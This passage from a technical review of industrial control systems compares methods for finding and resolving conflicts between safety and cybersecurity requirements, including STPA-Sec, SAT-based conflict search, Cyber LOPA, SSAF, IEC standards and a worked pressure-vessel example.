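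Suppose the context is "the pressure readings have stopped". Under the rule, this is a conflict, because closing the inlet lets an attacker force a shutdown, and leaving it open may let the pressure rise undetected. Adding the time since the last genuine reading to the context resolves most of the conflict, because the shield can wait briefly and then switch to a fallback controller with a wired sensor. The conflict returns only if that sensor also fails.

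STPA-Sec does not estimate how often any of this would happen. Malm and colleagues also note that it does not examine threats from outside the system, so the vessel analysis would not show how an intruder might reach the workstation. They suggest combining it with STRIDE, a Microsoft method that checks each part of a system for six kinds of threat, such as tampering and denial of service. Johnson and Kelly report that in a real automotive project, STPA-Sec was most useful at the concept stage but did not meet all the project's needs by itself.

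### Searching for contradictions

Agbo and Mehrpouyan automate part of the search. Their method has six phases: a safety analysis, a security analysis, a joint analysis based on a method related to STPA-Sec, a search for conflicts, a study of their causes, and a revision of the requirements. To study the causes, they translate the requirements into true-or-false statements and give them to a SAT solver, a program that checks whether all the statements can be true at once.

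An expired key on the vessel shows how this works. Let u mean "the shield acts on unauthenticated readings" and w mean "the shield has a wired sensor". The requirements are:

- Security: not u
- Safety: u or w, because the shield needs a reading
- Existing design: not w

The first statement makes u false, so the second can hold only if w is true, which the third rules out. The solver reports a contradiction, which engineers can remove by adding a wired sensor. Any two of these statements are compatible, so an analyst who compared requirements only in pairs would miss the conflict. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes an automated method based on STPA that compares constraints in pairs.

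In larger problems, the solver tries one assignment after another. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back to the choice that caused it and adds a rule that prevents the same contradiction. Its answer depends on how accurate and complete the translation is, since it cannot find a conflict with a requirement that nobody wrote down.

Agbo and Mehrpouyan tested the method on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. They set limits on quantities such as reactor pressure and the rate of each feed, then ran 50-hour simulations with and without three standard disturbances. One disturbance, a change in the ratio of two feeds, pushed feed A to 100 per cent, above its upper limit of 30.

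The test provides little evidence about conflicts between safety and security, because it found disturbances that broke safety limits and involved no security measure. The paper concludes that the disturbances should not be activated during production, but one of them is a varying cooling-water temperature, which a real plant cannot simply switch off. The logical formula also joins the feeds' limits with "or", so it can be satisfied by one feed within its limits while another is far outside them. Agbo and Mehrpouyan left conflicts over availability to future work, including the case where security requires a shutdown during an attack and safety requires the plant to keep running.

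### Adding attacks to the protection-layer calculation

Cyber LOPA, from Tantawy and colleagues, extends the usual protection-layer calculation with two ways for an attacker to disable the SIS: a direct attack, or an attack through the basic process control system (BPCS). With shorter symbols than in the paper, the formula is:

p ≤ (T − g₁d − g₂b(1 − d)) / ((1 − d)(g₃ − g₂b))

Here p is the highest acceptable probability that the SIS fails on demand because of ordinary faults. The other values come from the paper's example, a reactor that could overflow:

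| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Highest acceptable accident frequency | 1 per million years |
| g₁ | Frequency of situations that only the SIS could stop, if an attacker has directly compromised it | 148.7 per million years |
| g₂ | Frequency of such situations in which an attacker has directly compromised the BPCS | 7.6 per million years |
| g₃ | Frequency of such situations overall, before any attack on the SIS | 116.9 per million years |
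| d | Probability that a direct attack on the SIS succeeds | 0.003 |
| b | Probability that an attacker in the BPCS gets from there into the SIS | 0.0426 |

The numerator is the part of the target that remains after subtracting the share due to successful attacks. In the example it is 1 − 0.45 − 0.32 = 0.23. Dividing by 116.2 gives about 0.002, so the SIS may fail in one demand out of 500. The ordinary calculation would allow one in 113. If engineers built the SIS to that figure, accidents would be about 80 per cent more frequent than the target allows.

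The method has five main steps, and engineers may have to repeat the last three:

1. Identify the hazards and the equipment involved in each.
2. Estimate how easily an attacker could take over the BPCS.
3. Choose a target for the SIS with the formula, and design the SIS.
4. Estimate how easily an attacker could compromise that design.
5. Put the new estimates into the formula and revise the design if it fails.

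In the example, the first design had a better-protected link to the BPCS, which reduced b to 0.03, but d rose to 0.004. The formula then required a failure rate of at most about one in 650. The design achieved only one in 600, so it needed another round of design.

Under the formula, if d is above about 0.0067, attacks alone exceed the target, so no SIS is reliable enough to meet it.

Cyber LOPA finds cases where weak security makes a safety target unreachable, but it cannot find security measures that interfere with safety, because its formula has no term for delay or spurious trips. In the formula, a signature check that halved d would appear only as an improvement, even if it made the SIS too slow to prevent the accident.

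### Giving an attack a probability

The result is only as accurate as the values of d and b. Tantawy and colleagues based their estimate for the BPCS on penetration tests, a database of known software flaws and their own judgement. The two values for the SIS are design targets, not measurements. Small errors matter, because raising d from 0.003 to 0.004 with b unchanged would tighten the requirement from one failure in 500 to about one in 1,390, and the SIS would have to meet SIL 3 instead of SIL 2.

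Past attacks are a poor guide to these values. Menon and Vidalis point out that the likelihood of an attack changes when a flaw becomes public or a patch appears. It also depends on the consequences, because a more damaging attack may attract a more determined attacker. The usual risk formula, likelihood times consequence, treats the two as independent. Nigam and colleagues argue that failure probabilities based on faults no longer make sense once attacks are considered, because the probabilities of faults and attacks are of different orders of magnitude.

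Security specialists often avoid the problem by assuming that an incident will happen sooner or later, which the Control Global column describes as setting its probability to one. Engineers can then ask what would still protect the plant. If an intruder disabled the vessel's BPCS, alarm and SIS together, only the relief valve would remain, and it fails one time in a hundred. To keep bursts below one in a million years, such attacks would have to occur less than once in 10,000 years. With a second relief valve that failed independently, the limit would be once in 100 years. Nobody can prove either figure, but the comparison shows how much protection a mechanical layer adds.

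Cyber LOPA is most useful for finding how much attack risk a design can tolerate. Johnson and Kelly similarly recommend using probability to decide how much confidence a system needs, or to test how sensitive a result is. If a design works only when d is below 0.003, and the security team cannot say whether d is 0.001 or 0.01, the engineers should change the design.

### Merged or separate analyses

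Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020), in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, argue that a single number for both safety and security risk hides important differences. Their framework keeps the two analyses separate and joins them at set points. The safety and security teams first agree on common terms, then do their own analyses and jointly link the results. When something changes on one side, the links show which parts of the other side it affects. A second part of the framework covers human causes of uncertainty, such as whether the analysts are competent and who has authority to settle a disagreement.

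A case study linked 27 software safety requirements from IEC 61508 with 21 requirements from Common Criteria, a security standard for IT products. One group of linked requirements contained the safety requirement for a maximum response time and the security requirement to give important tasks priority. The links formed a Bayesian network, a model that updates probabilities as new facts arrive. If a user reports that a security requirement has failed, the network estimates the probability of a safety problem with timing, failure behaviour or communication.

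This network responds only to security requirements that have failed. If authentication works as intended but delays a trip, nothing in the network changes. A table in the paper lists existing methods for each kind of link between safety and security, and the entry for a security control that conflicts with a safety requirement is "ad-hoc". The network also does not represent time, and its links depend on expert judgement.

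Johnson and Kelly report that no method for merging safety and security analyses has been widely adopted. Some methods require long meetings, and security teams are often too small to attend them all. New patches can also arrive faster than the teams can repeat the analysis. Malm and colleagues add that analysts may spend too much effort on improbable events in a merged analysis.

They recommend estimating safety and security risks separately, since a high SIL does not imply a high security level or vice versa, but they want the teams to work together when identifying risks and when choosing measures. This seems the best arrangement for a large plant, because most conflicts come from the measures. For a single shield, one joint study may be enough. Malm and colleagues consider a joint study worthwhile when the system, the people responsible and the timing are the same for both analyses, and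 the team has the knowledge to do both.

### Which side should give way

IEC 62443 gives engineers a rule for settling conflicts. In control systems that must stay available, security measures must not harm essential functions unless a risk assessment supports the exception. Essential functions include safety functions, ordinary control and the operator's ability to see and operate the equipment. Malm and colleagues likewise say that security measures must not violate safety requirements, and that an emergency stop must work even when the system denies access.

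IEC 62859, the standard for coordinating safety and cybersecurity in nuclear plants, also puts safety first. Security must not interfere with the plant's safety objectives or weaken its separate layers of defence.

The technical report IEC TR 63069 is more balanced. Its principles are that security should protect safety functions, that safety measures should not weaken security, and that the two should be compatible. It lets safety engineers assess their functions assuming that the security measures work. BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025) lists a similar assumption, that the other team's measures are perfect, as a common mistake. Another technical report, ISA-TR84.00.09, is mainly about procedure. It adds security tasks to the stages of the safety lifecycle, so the two teams have to deal with each other's requirements before the design is final.

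"Safety first" is hard to apply when an attack causes the danger. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) shows that a prescribed response to a fault can help the attacker. After a fault, staff may connect diagnostic equipment or put a controller into maintenance mode, and a flaw that was out of reach may become exploitable. The paper models attacks, faults and safety responses together, and uses a planning program to search the model for routes to a serious failure. On a test bench with a simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, the search found no such route when the model included only attacks and faults. With safety responses added, it found one in which an attack caused a fault, the response to the fault allowed a second attack, and that attack caused the serious failure. The researchers then carried out every step on the test bench.

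One reply is that the rule should protect the safety function rather than every step in the emergency procedure. Closing the vessel's inlet comes first, but the diagnostic connection that follows can be read-only and expire after an hour. Another reply is that putting safety first can mean shutting the plant down, for example when an intruder controls the safety instrumented system (SIS).

Lotto, Brighente and Conti (2026), in *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems*, reject a fixed order of priority. For each possible response to an attack, they estimate the remaining attack risk and, separately, the physical harm the response could cause. Their method lets operators still see a suspect reading but reduces or removes its influence on automatic control. In a simulated power grid, taking away a device's authority to send commands sometimes caused physical harm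 by itself. Lotto and colleagues do not claim their method always improves control or guarantees safety.

The vessel needs a simple default, because nobody can compare estimates in the few seconds available. Engineers can compare the estimates in advance and program the result into the shield.

### Resolutions for the vessel

| Conflict | Resolution | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate readings or meet the deadline | Use a message authentication code (MAC) and include its worst-case time in the shield's delay | An intruder who has the key or controls the sensor can still send false readings |
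| Fall back when in doubt or resist forced shutdowns | Wait only as long as the last genuine reading allows, then use conventional control with a wired sensor | An attacker can still reduce output, and a faulty wired sensor leaves only the SIS and the relief valve |
| Patch quickly or keep the approved version | Patch the learned controller's computer at once, but test the shield's patches first and isolate the shield until then | The flaw stays open for weeks, and the isolation may block a genuine message |
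| Vary the timing to hide a key or keep it fixed | Use cryptographic code that always takes the same time | Power use may still reveal the key |
| Disconnect a suspect sensor or keep its readings | Keep the readings on the operators' screens but block them from raising the inflow | Operators may trust a false reading |

The conflicts in the first, third and fourth rows come largely from one way of meeting a requirement, and meeting it another way avoids most of the conflict. The forced shutdown is harder to settle because the attacker benefits from the protective response.

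### How well tested the methods are

The published evidence comes mostly from simulations and worked examples. Agbo and Mehrpouyan used a simulated plant, and Podder and colleagues used virtual machines connected to one. Tantawy and colleagues used a real industrial control system to control a simulated reactor. Johnson and colleagues linked requirements from two standards and say that a full evaluation would need an industrial application. None of these papers reports a trial on a working plant.

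Podder and colleagues reproduced an attack route step by step, which is the best evidence that a method can find a real conflict, although they used a test bench with known software flaws. It is unclear how many conflicts the other methods would miss or how many false ones they would report.

Companies do not appear to have settled on a method either. Malm and colleagues gathered views from seven companies, most of which make machinery. All seven mentioned IEC 62443, but none had an established procedure for applying a particular method, and they assessed safety and security separately. Only one knew IEC TS 63074, a specification on how security affects safety-related control systems.

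Tools that read a plant's own software could make realistic tests easier. *RISK* (2026) extracts rules such as valve limits and interlocks from industrial controller programs, combines them with the plant's detection and recovery rules, and maps how the rules affect each other. Engineers could run such a tool on a copy of the programs without disturbing production. They could also apply any of the methods to the original design of a finished project and count how many of the conflicts discovered later the method would have found.
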